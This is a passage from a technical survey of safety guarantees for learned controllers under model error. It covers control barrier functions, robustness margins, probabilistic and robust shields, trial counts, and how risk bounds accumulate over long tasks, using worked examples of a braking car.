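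A low penalty on slack is dangerous even when the model is perfect. Suppose the car is on the boundary at 20 m/s and the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². With p = 1, the program brakes at only 6.8 m/s², although full braking is available and would need no slack. This happens because a small violation of the safety condition adds less to the objective than the extra departure from the proposal needed to avoid it. With p = 100, the program brakes at 7.99 m/s². Designers can avoid this problem by allowing slack only after the strict program has failed. They can also record every use of slack, because non-zero slack shows that the guarantee has lapsed, possibly well before any accident.

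### Adding a margin

The most direct reply to model error is to tighten the condition beforehand by a robustness margin. Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a *robust CBF*, which in its simplest form requires

L_f h + L_g h·u + αh ≥ γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖²

where the designer chooses the two positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. The margin is largest where the action has the most influence on h, which is also where an error in the action does the most harm.

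If the delivered action is off by up to ε, the rate of h is off by at most ε‖L_g h‖. When ε is no larger than γ₁, the margin's linear term, γ₁‖L_g h‖, covers this error, and the original safe set stays forward invariant. When ε is larger, the uncovered part is at most (ε − γ₁)‖L_g h‖ − γ₂‖L_g h‖², which never exceeds (ε − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so h can fall no lower than −(ε − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). Earlier methods used only one of the two terms. The linear term alone covers errors up to γ₁ but gives no bound for larger ones, and the quadratic term alone generally guarantees only an inflated set, even for small errors.

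An engineer can build this filter without knowing ε, but needs it to determine which set is safe. This is still an advantage over the *measurement-robust CBF*, an older design for state errors, which requires a bound on the estimation error to compute the filter. If that bound is too large, no measurement-robust CBF exists. Assuming a smaller bound does not solve this, because the older theory gives no guarantee when the real error exceeds the assumed bound.

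Saturated brakes are a problem for both methods. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that any CBF can serve as a robust CBF if the action has no limits, but the car's braking is limited. Its worn brakes fall short by 0.8 m/s² at full braking, so γ₁ = 0.8 should cover them. But on the old boundary the tightened condition requires at least 8.8 m/s² of braking, more than even the model's brakes can deliver. The designer therefore has to redraw the safe set too, for example with h = d − v²/14.4. Full braking then has 0.8 m/s² in reserve, and a car at 20 m/s must start braking fully at 27.8 m instead of 25 m.

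The extra 2.8 m prevents a collision only if the brakes can deliver at least 7.2 m/s². If further pad wear reduces braking to 6.5 m/s², a car starting on the new boundary hits the obstacle at 6.2 m/s, almost as fast as before. The margin allows for weaker brakes, but a small shortfall below the new limit still causes a fast collision, so the margin's value depends on how well the engineers know the worst brakes in the fleet.

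Large margins soon make a CBF filter overly cautious. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor that extends one unit to either side of the centre line, while its intended path swings out to two units. They corrupted the state estimate so that the robot always seemed further from the walls than it was. An ordinary CBF filter failed with errors as small as 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot tolerated much larger errors, but when the error was only 0.1 it stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed its path. Raising the margins further can also shrink the range of errors the filter tolerates, because a filter with a very large margin reacts steeply to small changes in the state, so a given estimation error produces a bigger error in the action.

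### Adapting to the real system

A fixed margin has to cover the worst case for as long as the system is in use. An *adaptive CBF* starts with a broad range for the unknown quantities and updates its estimates of them during operation.

*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) uses a reference model, an ideal version of the machine whose response is known exactly. An adaptive controller steers the real machine to follow the ideal one and corrects its estimates whenever their behaviour differs. The safety filter acts on the command to the ideal machine and keeps that machine away from the boundary by a margin larger than the current gap between the two machines. The paper proves that this gap shrinks to zero, which reduces the margin to a small constant that the designer can make as small as desired.

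This covers unknown forces such as drag. Weak brakes are harder to handle because the real machine may need a command that would take the ideal machine over the boundary. For unknown actuator strength, Fisher and colleagues therefore apply the filter to the real machine's state. The filter uses the ideal model far from the boundary, the worst combination of parameters in the known range close to it, and a blend of the two in between. The width of the blending zone depends on the tracking gap, since a thin zone makes the command jitter.

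The method requires engineers to know the correct form of the equations, bounds on every unknown constant, and a minimum strength above zero for each actuator. The controller must also measure the full state. The theory puts no upper limit on the action, so it can call for harder braking than the car is capable of. If the brakes might have anywhere between 70% and 100% of their nominal strength, the car must leave 35.7 m to stop from 20 m/s until it has evidence that they are stronger than 70%.

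Such evidence comes only from using the brakes, since cruising on an empty road provides no information about them. Fisher and colleagues prove safety without requiring informative data, and they describe how to narrow the range when such data are available. They warn that this narrowing works only for quantities that stay constant, and brake pads wear. Suppose a summer of driving has narrowed the range to between 95% and 100%. If the pads then wear down to 90%, the true value lies outside the range and the guarantee no longer covers the car. Narrowing the range made the filter less cautious, but it also made the filter wrong sooner than it could have been with the original, broader range.

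Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, replace hand-tuned margins with an explicit formula. It requires known limits on how much h and its rate can differ between the real and ideal machines for a given tracking gap, and known limits on the errors in the controller's parameters. Part of the margin is proportional to the tracking gap, so the filter becomes less cautious as tracking improves. Another part is the limit on the parameter errors multiplied by the size of the state and of the command. That limit is a constant based on what the designers knew at the start, so this part of the margin remains even when the real machine follows the ideal one perfectly.

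Adaptation can also make control less smooth. Autenrieb and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flight with a mismatched model, in which the quadrotor hit an obstacle when it used an ordinary CBF filter. Two earlier adaptive filters prevented the collision but made the flight less smooth. Autenrieb and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the adaptive controller, which steers the quadrotor along the planned path, and the filter, which keeps changing the controller's action. Their own design changes the reference command before it reaches the controller, and it produced a smoother flight.

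### Transferring a certificate between models

Finding a barrier function for a detailed model is difficult, so designers would like to find one for a simple model and use it for the detailed one. For example, a certificate for a car whose brakes reach full force instantly might also serve for a car whose brakes take a fifth of a second to do so. At 20 m/s, the slower brakes add about 2 m to the stopping distance, and the transferred certificate would need a margin that covers this.

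*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to calculate that margin. It pairs each state of the detailed model with the closest state of the simple one. A *simulation function* V measures how far apart the paired states are, and an interface translates actions on the detailed model into actions on the simple one. The transferred barrier function is the simple model's h at the paired state, minus a margin that grows with V. The margin must grow fast enough to outweigh both the permitted fall in h and the remaining mismatch between the two models.

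To use the method, a designer needs the simulation function, the interface and a bound on the mismatch. Bousias and colleagues acknowledge that the first two can be hard to derive for complex systems, and they suggest learning them from data as future work. The margin makes the method more cautious because it removes part of the simple model's safe set.

The proof has a gap because a central step treats the CBF condition as if every action satisfied it, while a CBF only requires that at least one action does in each state. For the car on its boundary, only full braking satisfies the condition. The filter enforces the transferred condition directly on the detailed model, so the usual invariance argument still works as long as the quadratic program has a solution. The flawed step was meant to show that a solution always exists. Without a repair, the transferred guarantee may fail in the same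 way as the guarantee for the car with saturated brakes.

Their test also leaves open how well the margin works. They transferred a certificate to a full quadrotor model from a point mass whose acceleration the controller chooses freely, and the filter steered the simulated quadrotor past every obstacle. But they paired each quadrotor state with the point mass at the same position and velocity, and their interface makes the two accelerate identically, so the mismatch, V and the margin are all zero. The simulation shows that a barrier function designed for a simple model can guide a more complicated one when their motion matches. Testing the margin would require a mismatch between the models.

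Even a perfect transfer of the safety guarantee from the point mass to the quadrotor model would only show that another model is safe. The quadrotor model includes tilt, rotation and thrust, which the point mass lacks, so a designer can calculate how much extra clearance these require. Neither model includes a worn motor or a bent propeller, so comparing them cannot show how much margin those faults would need.

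## Proofs for shields and the effect of wrong transition probabilities

A CBF filter works from equations of motion. A shield works from a list of states, with the actions available in each state and the places each action can lead. A computer uses the list to decide in advance which actions to block. Könighofer and colleagues describe the construction, which for the car goes as follows:

1. Divide the world into a finite number of states and time into steps, as in the earlier grid for the car, where full braking takes 4 m/s off the speed in each half-second step.
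2. For each state and action, list every state that could come next. If there are several, an imaginary opponent chooses among them.
3. Write the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of states, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The car's rule is "always not crashed".
4. Mark the states that break the rule. Then mark every state in which, whatever the car does, the opponent has a reply that leads to a marked state. Repeat until no new states appear.
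5. In each unmarked state, permit only the actions after which every possible reply leads to another unmarked state.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. A car that starts there always has a permitted action, and every permitted action keeps it there, so by induction it never crashes in the model. The proof doesn't depend on how likely any reply is. In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues shield a delivery drone against a second drone that they model as trying to hit it. The guarantee holds whatever the second drone does, as long as it makes only moves that the model lists.

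The method suits rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps, such as "the drone never hits a building". It does not suit "the drone eventually reaches its destination", because however late the drone is, it may still arrive. Some rules depend on the past, such as "after sounding the horn, stay below 8 m/s for three steps". For these, the computer builds an *automaton*, a small machine that records just enough history to check the rule (here, a countdown from three), and runs the marking procedure on pairs of car state and automaton state. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the resulting graph.

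### One missing transition

When the car is 25 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the model lists only one result of full braking, which leaves the car 16 m away at 16 m/s. Suppose wet leaves can make the wheels slide for half a second, so that the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 15 m away. The shield orders full braking again, and the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The shield acted as the proof requires, but the model did not include the slide as a possible result.

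For CBFs, a bounded model error gives a bounded violation, at least while the car can still brake harder. An absolute shield has no comparable bound, because a transition missing from the model can lead to any state, including one where a crash is certain.

The designers could add the slide to the list, but they would then have to specify how often it can happen. If it can happen at every step, the opponent can choose it every time, so no moving car is safe at any distance and the shield forbids driving. If it can happen at most once per stop, the model needs one more variable to record whether it has happened, and the safe distance at 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 35 m. The guarantee is then useful again, but it depends on the assumption that a car slides on wet leaves at most once per stop, which somebody has to justify.

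### Permitting a limited risk

Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about sensors and actuators. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one in which they may always fail permits nothing useful. The compromise is the probabilistic version of the shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

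risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and h is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. R(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy could achieve from s′ over the remaining steps. The computer finds R by working backwards. R is 1 in a crashed state, 0 in a safe state with no steps left, and otherwise the risk of the least risky action. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. The shield in Pranger and Könighofer's sample program looks 15 steps ahead with a threshold of 5%.

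Suppose that the wheels slide on 1% of braking steps, independently of one another, and that δ is 2%. The car is 19 m from the obstacle and moving at 12 m/s, and the policy proposes to coast for half a second. The car would then be 13 m from the obstacle and need 9 m to stop, leaving 4 m to spare. A slide at 12 m/s uses up 6 m and causes a crash, while a slide at 8 m/s uses up 4 m and leaves just enough room. The risk of coasting is therefore slightly above 1%, nearly all of it from the first braking step. This is below δ, so the shield permits coasting, although braking at once would carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

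Now suppose that the true slide probability is 3%. The true risk of coasting is then 3.2%, but the shield still permits it because it compares the model's risk estimate with the threshold. The error is hard to notice at the time, since about 97 out of 100 such approaches end normally. A policy rewarded for arriving quickly will also tend to favour actions whose risk the model understates, like the optimiser that chose among misjudged routes.

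An absolute shield would not be affected by the difference between 1% and 3%, because it uses only the list of possible transitions. A probabilistic shield can fail because of wrong probabilities or missing transitions, since a missing transition is a probability wrongly set to zero. It also has two limits even when the model is perfect. If no action passes the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky one, whose risk may be far above 2%. A shield that checks each step separately can also permit the same small risk repeatedly.

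### How many clean trials a threshold needs

The probabilities usually come from trials. Suppose engineers brake on wet leaves n times and the wheels never slide. If the true slide probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives the record at least a 5% chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the *rule of three*: if a failure, such as a slide or a crash, never occurs in n independent trials, a 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

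After 100 clean trials, the bound is 3%. A cautious shield that uses the bound as the slide probability puts the risk of coasting at just over 3% and blocks coasting. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1% and the shield permits coasting, though about 155 trials would have been enough for this threshold. A shield that uses the observed frequency instead would set the slide probability to zero and permit coasting after a single clean trial.

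A bound from 300 stops on one afternoon with one set of tyres is weak evidence about other tyres, and a single slide among those stops would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even if the trials are independent, a car with a true slide probability of 3% would complete 100 trials without a slide about one time in twenty.

A shield also needs bounds on many transitions at once. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) divide the permitted 5% error among these bounds so that they all hold together with 95% confidence. With 1,000 transitions, their formula raises the rule-of-three bound from about 3/n to about 10.6/n. To reach 1%, engineers would need about 1,060 clean trials of every action in every state. The number of trials needed for each action in each state grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, but the total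 soon becomes large because each state and action needs its own trials.

### Shields for a whole range of models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use these bounds to build a shield for a robust MDP, where the uncertainty set is an interval for each transition probability. The shield also carries a budget of permitted risk from one step to the next. Suppose the car has a budget of 2%, and a slide on the next braking step has a probability of at most 1% but would make a crash certain. Allowing for that slide uses one percentage point of the budget. If the wheels hold, the car continues with a budget of about 1%, so it can't take a new 2% risk at every step.

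They prove that if the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy the shield permits meets the required safety level. If the calculations are exact and the way the model groups states meets some conditions, the best policy the shield permits also earns at least as much reward as any policy that is safe across the intervals. Wide intervals can still make the shield very cautious, and with too few samples the method sometimes could not produce a shield at all. Shields built from observed frequencies did not have this problem, but in simulation they often missed the required safety level when samples were few.

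The remaining assumption concerns the list of possible transitions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone cannot prove a transition impossible. They therefore assume either that the full list is known or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 identical outcomes in a row rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence. A brake failure that happens once in 100,000 stops violates the 1% minimum and would almost certainly not appear in those samples. No finite amount of testing can confirm the assumption, though one observed failure would refute it.

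### Shields that relearn the model

The method above collects its samples before the shield starts operating. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the learner collects them as it learns, and the program recalculates the shield at intervals, by default every 1,000 episodes. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower end and permits it.

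When a robust shield blocks an action, it also stops the learner from collecting data that might show the action to be safe, so an early lack of evidence can become permanent. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the learner ignore the shield and choose from all actions on a random 5% of steps, or about five steps in a 100-step episode. This is fine in a simulator but hard to accept on a road, although real-world data collection motivates their method.

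The method assumes that the full list of transitions is known and that the environment doesn't change. Engineers can test the second assumption by comparing early and late data, but detecting a change in the probability of a rare transition takes a lot of data. Only one of the method's three ways of estimating the probabilities gives a guarantee from a finite amount of data, and it isn't the default. With the default, the final policies in one simulated task failed more often than the shield's threshold allows.

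### Repairing an assumption after it fails

Neither of these methods can add a transition that the designers ruled out. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case. Its specification lists assumptions about the environment alongside the rules for the controller. A standard example is a mine pump, which must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because the pump could ignite the gas and cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur at once, the two rules conflict, and the specification no longer determines what the shield should do.

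A monitor checks every observed state against the written assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the learner's normal operation, and a program looks for weaker assumptions that fit what happened. Another program checks whether a controller could still keep all the rules under the new assumptions. If not, the repair weakens the rules too. In the mine, the pump is now required to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The new shield comes with a proof, but only for the weaker rules, so the mine may flood while the methane lasts. The repair is written in readable logic, so an engineer can see what it weakened.

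The monitor can detect only violations of assumptions that someone wrote down in terms of quantities the system measures, and it detects them only after they happen. If the car starts to slide at 25 m, the monitor can report it half a second later, when the car is at 15 m and still moving at 20 m/s. Repairing the specification at that point cannot recover the lost distance. The method is more useful when the first violation leaves time to respond, as might be the case with slowly rising water.

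Some of the assumptions can't be tested. Georgescu and colleagues also want the pump to clear high water eventually, which is impossible if methane can stay forever, so they assume that gaps of at least two methane-free steps keep recurring. Unlike "never both at once", which a single observation can refute, this assumption can't be refuted by any observation, because the air might still clear after a year of methane.

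### Proofs with unknown constants

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, keep the continuous equations and leave some of their constants open. An expert proves the shield safe once, for every value of those constants within stated bounds, and the bounds tighten as measurements arrive. One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_low and φ at most φ_high, a full braking command B gives a deceleration of at least

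b = θ_low·B − φ_high

and the train must always keep at least v²/(2b) of track ahead of it.

With the car's B of 8 m/s², initial bounds of θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.4 m/s² guarantee braking of 6 m/s², so the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.2 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 7 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 28.6 m.

The system subtracts each new bound's small chance of being wrong from a total allowance, typically about one in a million. Averaging measurements makes the bounds tighter for the same chance of error. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a one-in-a-million bound needs a margin of 2.4 m/s² when it uses a single measurement and 0.24 m/s² when it uses the average of 100. The learner may influence which measurements the system uses, but it must choose without looking at their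 values. Otherwise it could "p-hack", as Feng and colleagues put it, by keeping only the measurements that make unsafe actions look safe.

The form of the equation and the description of the noise remain assumptions. Engineers can test the noise on a workbench by measuring a known acceleration many times. They can also test whether braking is proportional to the command, but mostly for gentle braking, because few drivers make emergency stops often enough to provide the data that matter most. The constants must also stay fixed, as in Fisher and colleagues' adaptive filter, because the program replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter.

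Feng and colleagues do allow for measurements becoming less informative. In another example, where the slope of the track is unknown, the bound on its effect loosens as the train moves away from the last measurement. A designer could treat brake wear in the same way, given a maximum rate of wear. The track example uses a limit on how sharply the slope's effect can change from one metre to the next. Two measurements close together can show that this limit is too low, but measurements can't prove that it is high enough, because the effect may change more sharply between the measured points.

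### What the learned model leaves out

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, object that some earlier shields built from data guarantee safety only for the learned model and not necessarily for the system that produced the data. Intervals that account for sampling error extend the guarantee to that system, but no further. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled from a simulator in their experiments, so the "true" system in their theorem is the simulator. If a simulator doesn't include wet leaves, a bound based on three hundred clean stops in it is sound for the simulator but doesn't carry over to the road.

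Even with samples from the real machine, a shield treats all the situations within one state as identical, and this *abstraction* can hide differences that matter. The simplest example is rounding. If the car's distance is rounded to the nearest metre, 24.6 m becomes 25 m, the shield classifies the state as safe, and the car hits the obstacle at 2.5 m/s despite full braking. Rounding speed to steps of 4 m/s leads to a harder collision. A car travelling at 21.9 m/s is treated as if it were travelling at 20 m/s, and with 25 m to go it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

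The designers can always round distance down and round speed up, since less distance and more speed never make the car safer. This rounding adds caution, because a car at 20.1 m/s now counts as doing 24 m/s and must leave 36 m instead of 25.3 m. Many systems have no obvious safe direction for rounding. Reed and Lahijanian instead divide the continuous states into regions and calculate, for each action, the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in one region to another region. These intervals account for errors from both the learned model and the division into regions. The method requires a limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, which finite data cannot confirm, and a maximum size for random disturbances. They explain that without this maximum no guarantee could hold for an unlimited time, because a large enough disturbance would eventually push the system out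 of any bounded region.

Designers also leave out whole variables to keep the model small. Könighofer and colleagues mention temperature as something a drone's collision shield can ignore, but cold can weaken the battery and cause the drone to lose power above a building.

Suppose the car's slide probability is 0.5% when the brakes are cold and 5.5% when they are hot. If the brakes were hot in a tenth of the trials, the overall rate is 1%, and the shield permits coasting from 19 m at 12 m/s. On a long descent the brakes stay hot, and the real risk of coasting is about 6%, three times the threshold. More trials with the same mix of hot and cold brakes only narrow the interval around 1%. Engineers who suspect the problem can sort the trials by brake temperature and compare the rates, if the temperature was recorded.

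## How small errors add up over long tasks

The probabilistic shields of the previous section limit the risk of one manoeuvre or of the next few steps, but a car makes thousands of decisions on a single trip. If each step carries the same risk p of leaving the safe set, independently of the others, the chance of leaving it at least once in K steps is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. A risk of one in a million per step gives a risk of about 3.5% over the hour, and three in a million per step gives about 10%. To keep the hourly risk below 1%, the risk per step must stay below about 2.8 in ten million.

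Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, base a filter on this arithmetic. At every step, it searches for an action that keeps h at or above a set fraction of its current value with probability at least 1 − p. This is hard to check when p is tiny. If the designers know only the mean and variance of the next h, the condition that Mestres and colleagues derive requires the mean to exceed the required level by √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, or about 1,900 when p is 2.8 in ten million. If the designers also know that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), about five standard deviations are enough. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, warn that conservative bounds on each step easily add up over long tasks to a total that rules nothing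 out.

### Failures with a shared cause

Failures on different steps are often correlated, because a fault such as worn brake pads is present at every step. Suppose one car in a hundred has faulty brakes and a risk of one in ten thousand per step, while the other 99 have no risk. The average risk per step is again one in a million. A faulty car has a 97% chance of leaving the safe set within an hour, so the fleet average is just under 1%, compared with 3.5% if failures were independent. After 100 hours the fleet average is still only 1%, because the healthy cars never fail, whereas with independent failures it would be 97%.

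Correlation therefore improves the fleet's average here, but it does not help the person in the faulty car. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one failure in the hour cannot exceed 3.6%, the sum of the risks of all the steps.

In the central part of their proof, Mestres and colleagues multiply the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given that the system has been safe so far. This does not require failures to be independent, but the limit p must hold in every safe state and after every safe history. In the faulty car the risk is a hundred times the average, so a filter designed for the average car has no guarantee in the faulty one.

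### Following the margin instead of the risk

Using the same worst-case risk for every step ignores that a car with 9 m to spare is in less danger than one with 0.5 m. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) instead bounds the exit probability over K steps by tracking the value of h.

Their tool is the *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money is one if every game is fair or worse. *Ville's inequality* applies to a supermartingale W that is never negative:

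probability that W ever exceeds λ ≤ W₀/λ

A gambler who starts a fair game with £10 and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, she could stop on reaching £100 and leave with more than £10 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

Now suppose that a car is following another and h is its spare distance in metres, capped at B = 10. Gusts and the other driver make h vary, but the filter ensures that it falls by no more than μ per step on average. Then

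W_k = B − h_k + (K − k)μ

is a supermartingale, because the last term shrinks by μ at every step and offsets the average fall in h. W is never negative, and if h drops below zero, W rises above B. Ville's inequality therefore gives

exit probability ≤ 1 − (h₀ − μK)/B

If the car starts with 9 m to spare and μ is 1 mm, the bound is 20% after 1,000 steps and reaches 100% after 9,000 steps, which take a quarter of an hour. The designers cannot set μ to zero if the disturbances never stop, because when h is at its cap, a disturbance can only lower it.

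Applying the CBF condition on average gives a weaker result. If the expected h keeps at least a fraction β of its value at each step, the bound is 1 − β^K·h₀/B. With β = 0.99, this reaches 67% after 100 steps, because the condition lets the average margin shrink almost to zero.

*Freedman's inequality* uses more information about the disturbances. It needs the largest amount m by which h can fall below its expected value in one step, and a limit σ on the standard deviation of h from one step to the next. In return, h no longer needs a cap. With L = (h₀ − μK)/m and V = σ²K/m², the bound is

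exit probability ≤ (V/(L + V))^(L + V) · e^L

L is the number of worst-case steps that would use up the remaining margin, and V is the accumulated variance on the same scale. For the same car, with m = 0.2 m and σ = 0.1 m, the two bounds are as follows.

| Steps | Time | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 s | 11% | 3 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | 20% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 8 min 20 s | 60% | 85% |
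| 9,000 | 15 min | 100% | 100% |

Freedman's bound is far tighter than Ville's at first, because small disturbances mostly cancel and are unlikely to use up the 9 m margin within ten seconds. Later it becomes looser. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight as Ville's when the accumulated variance is small compared with the remaining margin and the margin is not too close to the cap.

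One test used a simulated walking robot that had to avoid an obstacle. Ville's inequality does not apply there, because the robot's distance from the obstacle has no upper limit. In a simpler simulation of up to 400 steps, Freedman's bound held for three kinds of noise but was clearly higher than the measured failure rate.

The bound can climb towards 100% even when the real risk does not. For a car that starts with half the maximum margin, Ville's bound on the risk is at least 50%, even over a single step. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) tightens this bound for Gaussian noise by replacing its straight-line dependence on the starting margin, h₀, with a curve. In the tests of *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026), fixed certificates guaranteed little safety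 over long tasks, while the guarantees from time-varying certificates came close to the measured values.

Theory also gives a reason to think the looseness is avoidable. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a suitable polynomial certificate exists whenever the true exit probability is strictly below the threshold from every permitted starting state. However, the certificate may have a very high degree, and finding it would then take a lot of computation.

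### Noise without a limit

Some of the decay in safety guarantees over long tasks reflects a real rise in the chance of failure. Take a system whose next state is the action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and which must stay between −1 and 1. Cosner and colleagues point out that even the best possible action, zero, has a more than 30% chance of failing at each step. The probability that the system leaves that range within ten steps is about 98%.

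Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) that the same thing happens more slowly with any bounded safe set and any unbounded noise. If the chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out is at least q per step whatever the controller does, the chance of surviving K steps is at most (1 − q)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows. No controller can guarantee safety forever, but this may matter little in practice. If q is one in a billion, a controller running at ten steps a second takes about three years to reach a 63% chance of failure.

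*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) adjusted the CBF condition for random noise in continuous time and claimed that the system would then stay safe for all time with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with a toy example and identified the flaw in its proof. The 2023 paper does prove safety with probability 1 for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow without limit near the boundary. It also discusses the role in that guarantee of unlimited control actions, which no real car's brakes can provide.

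### How model error builds up in an expected cost

For constrained optimisation, the corresponding result is the *simulation lemma*, which bounds how far a policy's expected cost in the model can be from its real expected cost. Suppose that in every state, the model's next-state distribution is within *total variation* distance ε of the real one, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than ε. Each step costs between 0 and c_max, so the discounted cost from any state is at most c_max/(1 − γ). Let Δ be the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's real and predicted costs.

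1. The cost of the current step is the same in both.
2. A wrong distribution of the next state changes the expected future cost by at most γε·c_max/(1 − γ).
3. From the next state on, real and predicted costs can again differ by up to Δ, which adds at most γΔ.

Therefore Δ ≤ γε·c_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γε·c_max/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and c_max = 1, the bound is 99. The total cost cannot exceed 100, so the lemma is almost useless for this policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the growth as quadratic in the *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here.

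This is a worst case, and an exaggerated one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof counts a fresh error of ε at every step, until the misplaced probability adds up to more than 100%. In fact, the real and predicted distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. Using this, they prove a bound that no one can improve. When the model's costs are correct, it is

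Δ ≤ c_max·[1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

For the numbers above it gives 49.7 instead of 99.

A system with a motor that can jam reaches this bound. The model assumes that the motor never jams, so it predicts a cost of 0. In reality, the motor jams with a probability of 1% per step and stays jammed, adding a cost of 1 on every step from then on, and the real cost is 49.7. If the motor freed itself after one step, the model's error would still be 1%, but the real cost would be only about 1. The fifty-fold difference comes from how long the jam lasts, which ε does not measure.

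For very small errors, the classic lemma and the tight bound nearly agree. At ε = 0.0001, both give about 1. The classic bound becomes useless when ε is about as large as 1 − γ, which is when the model is expected to go wrong about once within the effective horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that engineers should change how they train simulators, because a better analysis of the gap will not make it smaller.

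### When the length of the task does not matter

This decay is avoidable if the error has a hard limit. The earlier bound for a CBF filter with a bounded error, h ≥ −δ/α, does not depend on time, and the same holds for discrete steps. If the filter keeps the predicted next h at or above βh, and the real value is never more than e below the prediction, h never falls below −e/(1 − β). If the designers add a margin of e to the condition, the probability of leaving the original safe set is zero over any length of time, as long as every safe state has an action that satisfies the tightened condition.

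For example, the car with the redrawn safe set h = d − v²/14.4 can brake for obstacles every day for years without accumulating any risk, provided its brakes always deliver at least 7.2 m/s² and the other premises hold.

A hard guarantee can require a much larger safety margin than the system usually needs. In one of Cosner and colleagues' simulations, β is 0.99 and each disturbance is at most 1, so the worst-case argument guarantees only that h stays above −100. If the disturbances are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the long-run standard deviation of h is only about 4 (calculated from their equation). The designers would then be reserving 100 units for a long run of large disturbances in the same direction, which practically never happens. But if the disturbance is a constant bias, as with worn pads, they should expect such a run.

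Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider a system with known, continuous dynamics, a bounded safe set, and independent disturbances from a known bounded range, every part of which has some chance of occurring. They show that if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, a region that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of, then some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever. Otherwise, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 from every starting state.

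The method first computes a robust invariant set, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the chance of reaching it safely. If that chance is 99%, the system stays safe for all time with at least 99% probability, because the 1% risk applies only until the system enters the set.

### When a modest mismatch becomes serious

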